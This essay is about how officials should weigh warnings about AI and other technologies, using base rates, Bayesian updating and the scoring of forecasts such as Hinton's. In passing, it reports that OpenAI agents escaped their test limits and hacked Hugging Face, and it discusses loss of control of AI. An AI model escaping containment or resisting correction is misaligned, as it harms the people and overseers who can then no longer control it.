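# When governments and firms are right to discount warnings about transformative technology

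## What it means to discount a warning

Governments and companies hear many warnings about new technologies. A warning is a public claim that a technology will cause serious harm or upheaval unless someone acts. Many past warnings came to nothing, and the ministers and chief executives who receive new ones usually know that, so they naturally discount them. People discount a warning when they believe it less, or respond to it less or later, than they would if they took it at face value. Discounting is sometimes correct and sometimes leads to a preventable disaster, and decision-makers have to choose before anyone knows which it will be.

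Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, received such a warning at the end of November 2026, in a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's body for evaluating advanced AI. The next day he read parts of it to a committee of MPs. According to the transcript in Liam Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the Institute's staff believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a blunter passage, in which the Institute saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

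Other public figures had already dismissed such warnings. In September President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings*, 2026). The comparison weakens his case, because scientific evidence supports the climate warnings. In October Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, dismissed tech leaders' warnings as "apocalyptic hyperbole" (Lester, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*, 2026). A commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the plainest version of the reasoning behind such dismissals. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* treats AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including a 1964 claim in the *New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine.

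### What a poor track record is worth

The core of the CSIS argument is sound. The share of similar past warnings that came true, called the base rate, is a sensible place to start. As a made-up example, suppose an official collects the past cases that count as similar (the reference class) and finds that 1 in 20 came true. Knowing nothing else about the new warning, the official should give it a starting probability of 5%, called the prior.

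Even if every past warning was wrong, the prior probability that a new one is true should not be zero. If 18 out of 18 warnings were false, that is evidence that true warnings are rare, but it does not show they are impossible. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary true case and one imaginary false case before calculating the share of true warnings, which changes it from 0 out of 18 to 1 out of 20. A prior of exactly zero would also be useless, because no later evidence could change it.

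Then the official looks at what is particular to this warning: a test result, say, or a leaked memo. The thing to ask about any such evidence is how many times more probable it is if the warning is true than if it is false. That number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior, and in the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives, the combination is a single multiplication:

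posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

"Posterior" means "after the evidence". If a warning has a 1 in 20 chance of being true before the evidence, the odds are 1 to 19. If the evidence is four times more likely when the warning is true than when it is false, the odds become 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/(4 + 19), or about 17%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 warnings are true, and this sort of evidence accompanies 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of four. The evidence then accompanies 40 true warnings and 190 false ones, so a warning with such evidence has a 40 in 230, or 17%, chance of being true.

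The chance that a warning is right also depends on how common the predicted event is, so the 80% is not the answer by itself. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* illustrates this with a blood test. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. That is a likelihood ratio of 100, far stronger than most evidence about a new technology. Yet someone picked at random who tests positive has only a 9% chance of having the disease. Police in Cardiff ran into the same problem at the 2017 Champions League final, where their face-recognition software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470, of whom 2,297 were false positives.

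So an official can take a warning seriously, examine the evidence carefully and still think the warning is probably false. But the evidence in the worked example more than tripled the probability that the warning was true, from 5% to 17%. Someone who looks at that evidence and keeps saying "we've heard this before" has not updated the original 5%.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that there is no starting figure, or prior, for the largest claims about AI. They point out that a car insurer can estimate one driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has a comparable set of cases for human extinction by AI. They are right that the prior is then a matter of judgement, and the choice matters a lot because, on the same evidence, a prior of 1 in 100 leads to about 4% and a prior of 1 in 5 leads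 to 50%. But if history offers no fair comparison to support high estimates, CSIS can't rely on one either.

### Believing it less, doing less, doing it later

Nobody can read a decision off the 17%. An official who has got that far can still go wrong in two directions. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. A miss is a real danger that nobody acted on in time. (The words "even if nobody had acted" matter, because a harm that people headed off, an averted harm, can look just like a false alarm afterwards.)

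Responding to a false alarm can waste money, cause needless fear and leave regulators with less credibility when the next risk comes along, according to Allan Mazur's book on health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s. Ignoring a true warning lets the harm happen. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American points out, but people sensibly keep them because leaving the building is a small nuisance compared with a fire. A 17% probability is more than enough to justify a precaution that easy, but may be far too low to justify shutting down an industry. The cost–loss rule sets the probability at which acting is worthwhile by comparing the cost of acting with the loss it prevents.

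Critics who complain that a government was slow to respond to a warning could mean that it believed the warning less than the people issuing it wanted, that it did less about it, or that it did the same things later. These are separate choices, and each needs its own defence.

A government or firm can discount a warning by believing it less, doing less about it, or acting on it later. The case for believing it less is a low base rate or weak evidence, whatever the remedy costs. The case for doing less is that the remedy costs too much, would not work, or would prevent less harm than the same money spent elsewhere. A government could be certain of a danger and still do little, if no available remedy would help. Acting later is a bet that officials will learn something useful by waiting and that the lead time, meaning how long the protective measure takes to put in place, is short enough that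 they can still act afterwards.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes sceptics who discount the warnings in different ways. Some call AI doom speculation to which nobody can assign a probability, which is a reason to believe it less. Others want attention and resources to go first to climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, which is mainly a reason to do less about AI. A few put the danger centuries away and expect future people to be better placed to deal with it, which is a reason to act later only if the danger is that far off.

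Arguments often shift from one of these to another. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, argued that exaggerated fears were crowding out reasonable discussion of generative AI, and that lawmakers should pause new rules aimed at it until the hysteria died down. Exaggeration is a reason to believe the fears less, but justifying a pause also requires explaining what lawmakers would know once everyone had calmed down and why rules written then would still come in time.

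The same person can also discount a warning in one choice and heed it in another. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, wanted countries to strengthen their defences, according to Ahmed's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (28 September 2026). Three days later, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that he had asked for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". A minister can think the mood too gloomy and still want better defences, because they are worth having even if disaster is fairly unlikely. By 2 December he was suggesting that he did worry about extinction, according to Lynch's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* (2026).

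Burnham responded promptly, but his response was modest relative to the danger described in the letter. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists a new Cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham, calls to the heads of AI companies, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. None of these steps requires much confidence that the Institute is right. The Straits Times reported that he also conceded the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act, so he barely discounted the warning on timing.

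### Reasons for a delay and causes of a delay

Waiting is easiest to defend when better evidence is coming. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an international scientific report on the "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may turn out ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. That evidence may not arrive on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI developers keep much of what they know about their products proprietary, and that commercial considerations make sharing difficult. An official who waits without asking for that information may therefore know little more in a year.

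A delay is therefore justified if an official could write down the reasons for it on the day, including what they expect to learn, by when, and why the protective measure could still be ready in time if the news is bad. Many real delays have causes but no such justification. Max Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* analyses events that surprise an organisation or a nation although the information needed to anticipate them was available, and traces them to individual thinking, organisations and politics. His examples in Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014) include airline security before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the New Orleans levees. Leaders may be overconfident, or may deliberately ignore warning signs because attending to them would be expensive or politically awkward.

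A crowded agenda does similar damage even when no one deliberately ignores a warning. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* describes valid warnings that never lead to decisions because officials can absorb and act on only so much. Limited attention can justify discounting a warning if someone compared it with whatever displaced it, but usually no one did.

Inertia can also come from procedures. After the July 2021 floods in Luxembourg, a researcher at the University of Reading and colleagues reconstructed the scientific warnings and the official responses. There were warnings, but many warning systems trigger action based on certainty rather than probability. Under such a system, a warning of a 17% chance triggers no action, however high the stakes.

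Lobbying is harder to see from outside. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan after several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the letter, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research funder. She did not allege that lobbying had delayed anything. But if the government chose to stay with voluntary commitments, the public would need to know its reasons to tell whether it had judged them sufficient or was doing the companies a favour.

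Hindsight makes warnings look easier to judge than they were. Christoph Meyer, who studies warnings about violent conflict, asks in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) whether the literature exaggerates the quality of the ignored warnings and underestimates how hard it was to know whom to believe. When a discounted warning comes true, that does not prove it was wrong to discount it. An official who correctly gives each of a hundred separate warnings a 17% chance of coming true should expect about 17 of them to do so.

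### What a technology can do and what it will do to people

Some warnings are about what a system will be able to do, and others are about how it will affect jobs, security or lives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between demonstrating a capability, deploying it and transforming society, because these may happen on different timelines. It recommends different triggers for different policies, where a trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that sets off a stated response. Security policy should respond to demonstrated capabilities and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is much worse than building test facilities too early. Labour market policy can wait for measurable effects such as displaced workers or falling wages. Delay may therefore be reasonable after a warning about jobs but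 reckless after one about weapons, even when both concern the same AI model.

The two types of claim also have different track records. The 1964 famine prediction was about impact, so its failure does not help in judging whether a model can find flaws in software. Impact claims also carry extra uncertainty, because they usually depend both on a capability and on what people do with it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive within two years, and a 25% chance that serious harm will follow if it does. If the harm could not happen without the capability, its probability is 15%. Even a flawless demonstration of the capability would raise that only to 25%, because the remaining uncertainty is about adoption, defences and law, which a laboratory test cannot settle.

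The Institute's letter makes both types of claim. It says that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this is speeding up development, which someone with access to the companies can check today. It also says that the result could be significant harm, which is a claim about impact and much harder to test.

To handle such a letter well, an official first rewrites it as claims that events could prove right or wrong, separating capability from impact. The official then estimates the base rate, checking which apparent false alarms were really averted harms. For AI, the official also examines the record of earlier forecasts and alarms separately. Only then does the official weigh the new evidence and the motives of whoever presents it. The official applies the cost–loss rule to the resulting probability and picks a response that can grow or shrink as the evidence changes. Two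 warnings from 2026 are good tests of this procedure. One is about AI-assisted cyberattacks, which are already happening. The other is about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Anyone who believes a warning can also follow these steps in advance to find out what a doubtful institution will need from them.

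## Writing the warning down as a claim that can be scored

Nobody can estimate how likely a warning is to be true without knowing what would make it true. "AI threatens our water supply" could mean anything from a hacked billing system to a city without running water, and it sets no deadline. An official could use a more specific warning, such as this made-up example: "There is a 5% chance that before the end of 2028, AI agents will break into a water company's control systems and cut off water to at least a million people for a week. Water companies should install manual controls by next winter."

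A usable warning states six things: the event, its size, the date, the mechanism, the probability and the action requested. The event and its size determine which outcomes count, so nobody can later present a two-hour outage as proof. With a date, officials know when to stop waiting. The mechanism gives them something to check in the meantime, such as whether AI agents can get into control systems at all. Without a probability, they can't tell how surprised to be if nothing happens. The action needs its own entry because someone can be right about a danger and wrong about the remedy.

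Real warnings are rarely this complete. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called a "godfather" of AI.

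Hinton had given a narrower warning at a Toronto conference in 2016, saying that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. He reasoned that the software could get far more experience than a doctor, according to a paraphrase in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*.

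| Part | 2023 extinction statement | Hinton's 2016 remark |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI causes human extinction | Deep learning does better than radiologists, at a task he did not specify |
| Size | Everyone | The whole profession, by implication |
| Date | None | 2021, or perhaps 2026 |
| Mechanism | None | Software learns from far more cases than a doctor can |
| Probability | None | No figure, but "completely obvious" implies near-certainty |
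| Action | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Stop training radiologists |

### The statement without a date

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the organisers kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the aim was to open up discussion. That is a reasonable aim, but it led to a statement that no outcome could prove wrong. If people are still here in 2100, a signatory can say that the risk was real and humanity was lucky.

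An official therefore shouldn't count the statement as either a false alarm or a success. The missing date isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary, since someone can have good reason to expect a harm without knowing when it will happen. The official can still judge the claim about priorities today. Anyone who thinks AI is a thousand times less likely than a pandemic to cause a catastrophe can reject the comparison without waiting to see what happens.

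The official can also ask individual signatories for the missing parts. Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks had named some mechanisms in an email to a news outlet, including AI-designed bioweapons. Hinton gave a date and a probability in an interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), putting the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%.

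Even then, the event needs to be defined precisely. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) attaches the same range to societal collapse. Societies can collapse without humanity dying out, so an official comparing Hinton's number with someone else's must first find out which event each person meant.

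### The remark with a date

The longer of Hinton's two deadlines has passed, and American radiologists are doing very well. An economist interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* says their number has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that hospitals also increased training posts from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, contrary to Hinton's advice.

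If the forecast was that hospitals would stop needing radiologists, it failed. But the number of radiologists is a poor test of whether software can read scans, because Americans were also getting older and more of them had health insurance. In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

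Hinton did better on that narrower reading. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists only a year after Hinton spoke. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. Most look for a single finding in a single type of image, however, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. Newer systems do more, and *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes some that draft a preliminary interpretation. A fair scorer would say that Hinton was right about many separate tests, and early on some of them, but wrong about when software would outdo a radiologist on whatever scan came in.

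His advice depended on much more than accuracy. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, though the share is probably higher for those who now work remotely. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover software that works alone. Faster reading can also create more work. After hospitals replaced film with digital systems in the early 2000s, Americans had many more scans, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

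The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's 2016 warning in person, separates its prediction about images from its prescription about training. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the prescription depended on medical practice, law and demand, which were outside his field. A health ministry that had followed the prescription would have cut its intake of radiology trainees ahead of a shortage. The radiology trainee who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

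### What a quiet outcome is worth

Hinton's remark could be proved wrong at its deadline because "completely obvious" leaves little room for any other result. Warnings that give a low probability are harder to prove wrong. In a modern version of Aesop's fable, a boy cries that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he repeats the warning, and there is still no wolf. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all.

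In a version of the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the boy warns each day of a 5% chance of a wolf, and the villagers judge him as if he had said a wolf was coming. Even if his estimate is exactly right, no wolf will come on about 19 days out of 20. But a boy who made up the 5% could use the same excuse, so the villagers need a long record of warnings and outcomes to tell the two apart.

Suppose the warnings are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the next. If each has a 5% chance of coming true, the probability that none of ten comes true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For fifty warnings it is about 8%. If a sceptical villager puts the chance at 0.5%, a tenth of the boy's figure, the probability that none of ten comes true is about 95%. After ten such warnings, the likelihood ratio is therefore 95/60, or about 1.6 in the sceptic's favour.

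| Quiet warnings in a row | Probability if the true rate is 5% | Probability if the true rate is 0.5% | Factor gained by the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 36% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 8% | 78% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% | 102 |

A villager who initially thought the two views equally likely would give the sceptic's view a probability of 61% after ten quiet days and 91% after fifty. A single wolf would cancel about fifty quiet days, because each quiet day multiplies the odds in the sceptic's favour by about 1.05, while each wolf multiplies the odds in the boy's favour by ten.

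By the same arithmetic, a failed warning counts heavily against a forecaster who was confident. If someone gives an event a 95% chance and it doesn't happen, that outcome was ten times more probable on the view that the event was a coin toss. This single miss counts against the forecaster as much as fifty quiet days count against the boy.

Real warnings don't fit the table exactly. Ten warnings in the same year about the same AI model are closer to one warning than to ten, so their failure to come true is weaker evidence than the first row suggests. The table also assumes that responding to a warning doesn't change the outcome, but the villagers who ran out on the first day may have frightened off a wolf.

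Hinton's 20% over 20 years shows how slowly a single long-range warning can be tested. Spread evenly, it comes to about 1.1% a year, so a year without catastrophe has a probability of nearly 99% even if he is right. Extinction can't happen repeatedly, so nobody will ever have a series of outcomes to score. An official can instead use the mechanism behind the warning to write smaller claims that can be checked sooner, for example that AI agents will escape a developer's test environment by a given date. Constantin reports that Hinton told the Guardian people had once dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents that learn to talk to each other, "and it's all happened". A dated claim written in advance would have earned him more credit than a recollection, because people remember their hits more easily than their misses.

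### Scoring something that nobody predicted

Many warnings are scored badly on claims they don't contain. Calls for action are especially easy to misread. Signatories to a Center for AI Safety statement asked for the risk of extinction from AI to be a priority alongside nuclear war, without comparing the size of the two risks. But the center headed its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* used much the same phrase.

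Calls for regulation need the same care. In October 2026, Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed a letter, which Constantin also describes, asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. The letter contained no forecast, so it will not be a failed prediction if no such model ever causes a disaster. Critics can still argue that the body would waste money, but they would have to discuss its cost and what it would prevent.

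People can also treat a worst case as a forecast. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." Asked about Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate, Huang said it had no grounding in science. He has a point about the number, since Scribner notes that Hinton had told CNN in August that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". But a 10% chance of catastrophe leaves a 90% chance of none, so the absence of a catastrophe so far does not make the estimate wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and was not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on how much people would lose by avoiding the risk.

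Retellings have also distorted the forecast. Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, cites Hinton's "infamously wrong" prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021, which is much more than Hinton said. An anonymous online archive, Boys Who Cried AI, leaves out the "ten years" and marks the forecast wrong because the number of radiologists grew. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, sets the remark beside a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco area, but technologists take the scans, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read them. Cantrill's underlying argument still holds despite the misquotation. Hinton did not consider what radiologists do all day, which is a reason to give less weight to his claims about how AI will affect a profession he has not studied, but a much weaker reason to doubt his claims about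 what the software can do.

People who issue warnings can also undermine the scoring by moving the deadline. Hinton gave both five years and ten in his 2016 remark, and in 2025 he said that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He may be right about the direction, but a claim with no deadline can never be proved wrong, because there is always more time. A forecaster may have good reasons to change a date, and officials should listen to them, but the new date makes a new claim, and the old one should still be scored as it stood. Hinton's 2016 remark would then be scored as wrong about the whole job of reading scans within five years, with partial credit for individual findings, and any new version would need a new date.

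## Finding how often similar warnings came true

People who want officials to ignore a warning about AI often argue that people once feared trains, electricity and coffee, that nothing terrible happened, and that those who fear AI are probably wrong as well. Techdirt's *New Book Highlights How Technology Isn't Killing Society* (2010) has a longer list from a book by the journalist Nick Bilton, who argues that the techno-apocalypse never comes. Some people in nineteenth-century Britain expected locomotives to blight crops, terrify livestock and asphyxiate passengers. Other people thought that the printing press would destroy the clergy and the state, or that comic books would corrupt the young.

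Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the coffee version that one false alarm shows only that false alarms sometimes happen, which everybody already knew. He compared the reasoning to saying that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish, AI must be a fish too. He could also list opposite mistakes, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which people worried too little about until they had done a great deal of harm. Coffee is also a poor example of a false alarm. The monarchs who disliked coffee houses feared that they would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

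Alexander admits that people on his own side argue the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard discovered how to produce one. This example is a good reason not to be completely certain that something is impossible, but it doesn't show how often experts who call something impossible are wrong.

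### Counting instead of listing

The trains argument is much stronger if it is about alarms in general. If 95 of every 100 past alarms about technology were false, an official would have good reason to doubt the next one, even though no single example proves anything. This is the base rate reasoning from the first section, and it requires a count of the alarms that came true as well as those that didn't. Alexander suspects that nobody has made such a count, and that it may be impossible.

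A list of examples is a poor substitute for a count because its value as evidence depends on how the examples were chosen. The Techdirt article names ten inventions that people feared, including the bicycle, the radio and the washing machine. Suppose all ten fears were false. If Bilton had drawn them at random from every alarm in history, they would be strong evidence that alarms rarely come true. Ten false alarms in a row have a probability of about 60% if 5% of alarms come true, but only about 0.1% if half do, a likelihood ratio of roughly 600 in the sceptic's favour. If Bilton deliberately looked for false alarms, he would have found ten in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the official should learn nothing from the list.

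People who collect ignored warnings make the same mistake in reverse. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blog by a professional investor, reviewed a book about "Cassandras", people whose correct warnings went unheeded. One of them had predicted the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. The reviewer was unimpressed, because thousands of similarly competent people are always warning that something is wrong with some company, and the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones. With so many warnings to choose from, the book's authors could find a Cassandra after any disaster.

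Some entries on such lists are also hard to score. Bilton's list includes the car, and more than a million people die on the world's roads each year. Whether the early alarm about cars was false depends on exactly what people feared, which a list of inventions doesn't record.

### Thirty-one American health alarms

Mazur, whose book on health warnings came up earlier, counted how often such warnings came true. He took his cases from Edward Lawless, whose team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had worried part of the American public. Lawless chose 45 for detailed study, and Mazur used 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971. They include asbestos, thalidomide, birth control pills and the flavouring MSG, according to *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), a seminar notice from the think tank Resources for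 the Future.

He chose old cases because scientists often need decades to settle whether something is harmful. Some of the verdicts had changed since Lawless published his book in 1977. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, an article in the think tank's magazine, *Resources*, lists 18 of the warnings (58%) as valid and 13 (42%) as false.

Mazur then looked for features that people could have noticed when each warning first appeared. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizens' groups. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health threats.

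Warnings that journalists or their sources worked hard to publicise were no more or less likely to be true than those that got routine coverage, so heavy coverage has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Officials are mistaken if they believe a warning because it is on every front page, or dismiss it as media hysteria for the same reason.

The source of a warning is more useful. Suppose that scientists at recognised institutions issued 16 of Mazur's 31 warnings, of which 13 were true, and other people issued 15, of which 5 were true. (The split is made up, but it fits his totals and his finding about sources.) Scientists would then have issued 13 of the 18 true warnings, or 72%, and 3 of the 13 false ones, or 23%. The likelihood ratio is about 3, so a warning from one of these scientists would raise a prior of 5% to about 14%.

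Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT would have scored poorly on both of the features Mazur found useful. She had some scientific training, but she wrote *Silent Spring* as a journalist, outside any scientific institution. Her warning also wasn't isolated, because her readers remembered a recent false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. But DDT was harming wildlife. The features affect how likely a warning is to be true, but an official who rejected every warning that did badly on them would have rejected one of the most important of the period.

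The 58% is a rough estimate. Lawless meant his cases to be representative but did not choose them by strict criteria. He also started with alarms that had reached the news, so the count leaves out warnings that no editor thought worth printing. Many of those were probably nonsense, so the share of all warnings that came true was probably lower. With only 31 cases, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, even if they were a random sample.

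### Eighty-eight accusations of needless regulation

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for regulatory precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Their chapter is in a European Environment Agency report that is mostly about real dangers governments ignored. For an earlier volume, the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none that were suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting.

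They then tested each accusation. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities had acted to reduce a suspected risk, such as by banning a product or requiring a label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked for this evidence first from international scientific panels, then from national ones, and used journal articles only if there was neither.

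| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| There was an alarm, but nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The accuser had overlooked another harm | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The issue was a trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The regulation was needless | 4 | Saccharin |

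Only four accusations, or 4.5%, passed. One was the American mass vaccination programme of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Another was the Food and Drug Administration's long reluctance to let companies irradiate food to kill bacteria. In the third, the Department of Agriculture had more maize planted in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to return, but the disease did much less damage than the year before. The fourth was the sweetener saccharin, which had to carry a cancer label from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it doesn't do so in people, because the mechanism is peculiar to rats. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody could have known this at the time, so the label was reasonable even though it turned out to be unnecessary.

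### Why 42% and 4.5% can both be right

Mazur found that 42% of alarms were false, while Hansen and Tickner confirmed only 4.5% of their cases as false alarms. The two studies counted different things, so quoting only one figure to argue for or against precaution can mislead.

Mazur counted alarms, whether or not a government acted on them, while Hansen and Tickner counted regulations. The alarm over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine was false, and it did harm because British vaccination rates fell. It isn't among Hansen and Tickner's four false positives because no regulator stopped parents from having their children vaccinated. Coffee is also on the list, over a supposed link with pancreatic cancer, and they ruled it out because no regulator had restricted it.

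Their test is also strict in one direction. When scientists disagree about a risk, the regulation doesn't count as needless, and that happened in 32 cases, more than a third of the total. If those cases are left out, the share of needless regulations rises to 4 in 56, or 7%. If every one of them eventually proved harmless, and regulators had acted in all of them, it would be 36 in 88, or 41%. (That this is so close to Mazur's figure is a coincidence.)

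The largest difference is that the 88 cases are accusations of over-regulation, collected mostly from a few writers who thought that governments regulate too much. The 4.5% is therefore the share of accusations that stood up to a strict test. It isn't a base rate for warnings, and it doesn't mean that the warnings in the other 95.5% of cases were true. Hansen and Tickner suggest that some companies and think tanks claim over-regulation as a deliberate strategy. If so, the low figure partly reflects how careless the accusers were.

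Part of the disagreement is about the evidence. Seven cases on the list are attributed to Mazur's book, and none of them passed the test. Hansen and Tickner classified two of them, mercury in fish and MSG, as real risks. Classifying MSG as a real risk is debatable, since American regulators still consider it generally safe to eat.

Cox made a similar complaint in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) about the original journal version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox thought it an excellent idea to check how often precaution leads to mistakes, but objected that the criteria were questionable and that the study had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real". Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but are confident that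 genuine false positives are few.

They also say that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, the real dangers that governments ignored. Their study can't show that, because nobody counted the false negatives in the same way. The agency's first volume contained only case studies of ignored dangers. Like Bilton's list, it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Of the two studies, only Mazur's gives a base rate that officials could use, and it covers only prominent health alarms, roughly half of which came true. Anyone who proposes a prior of 5% for another kind of warning ought to explain why that kind is so much less reliable.

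### Firms that hear "adopt or die"

Companies hear a different kind of warning, usually from people with something to sell, that competitors will ruin them if they don't buy a technology now. People often support this warning with the hype cycle, the supposed path of a new technology from excitement through disappointment to ordinary use. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced the idea in 1995, and Gartner has published charts placing emerging technologies on the curve ever since. If every technology followed the curve, a slump would be no cause for concern, because recovery would come next.

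Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts to see what had happened to the technologies on them. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reproduces the opening of his article. Of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped noticing it, "emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition took decades longer to mature than Gartner had expected. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well." Few technologies went through an identifiable cycle, and Gartner missed the early stages of most of the important technologies adopted since 2000.

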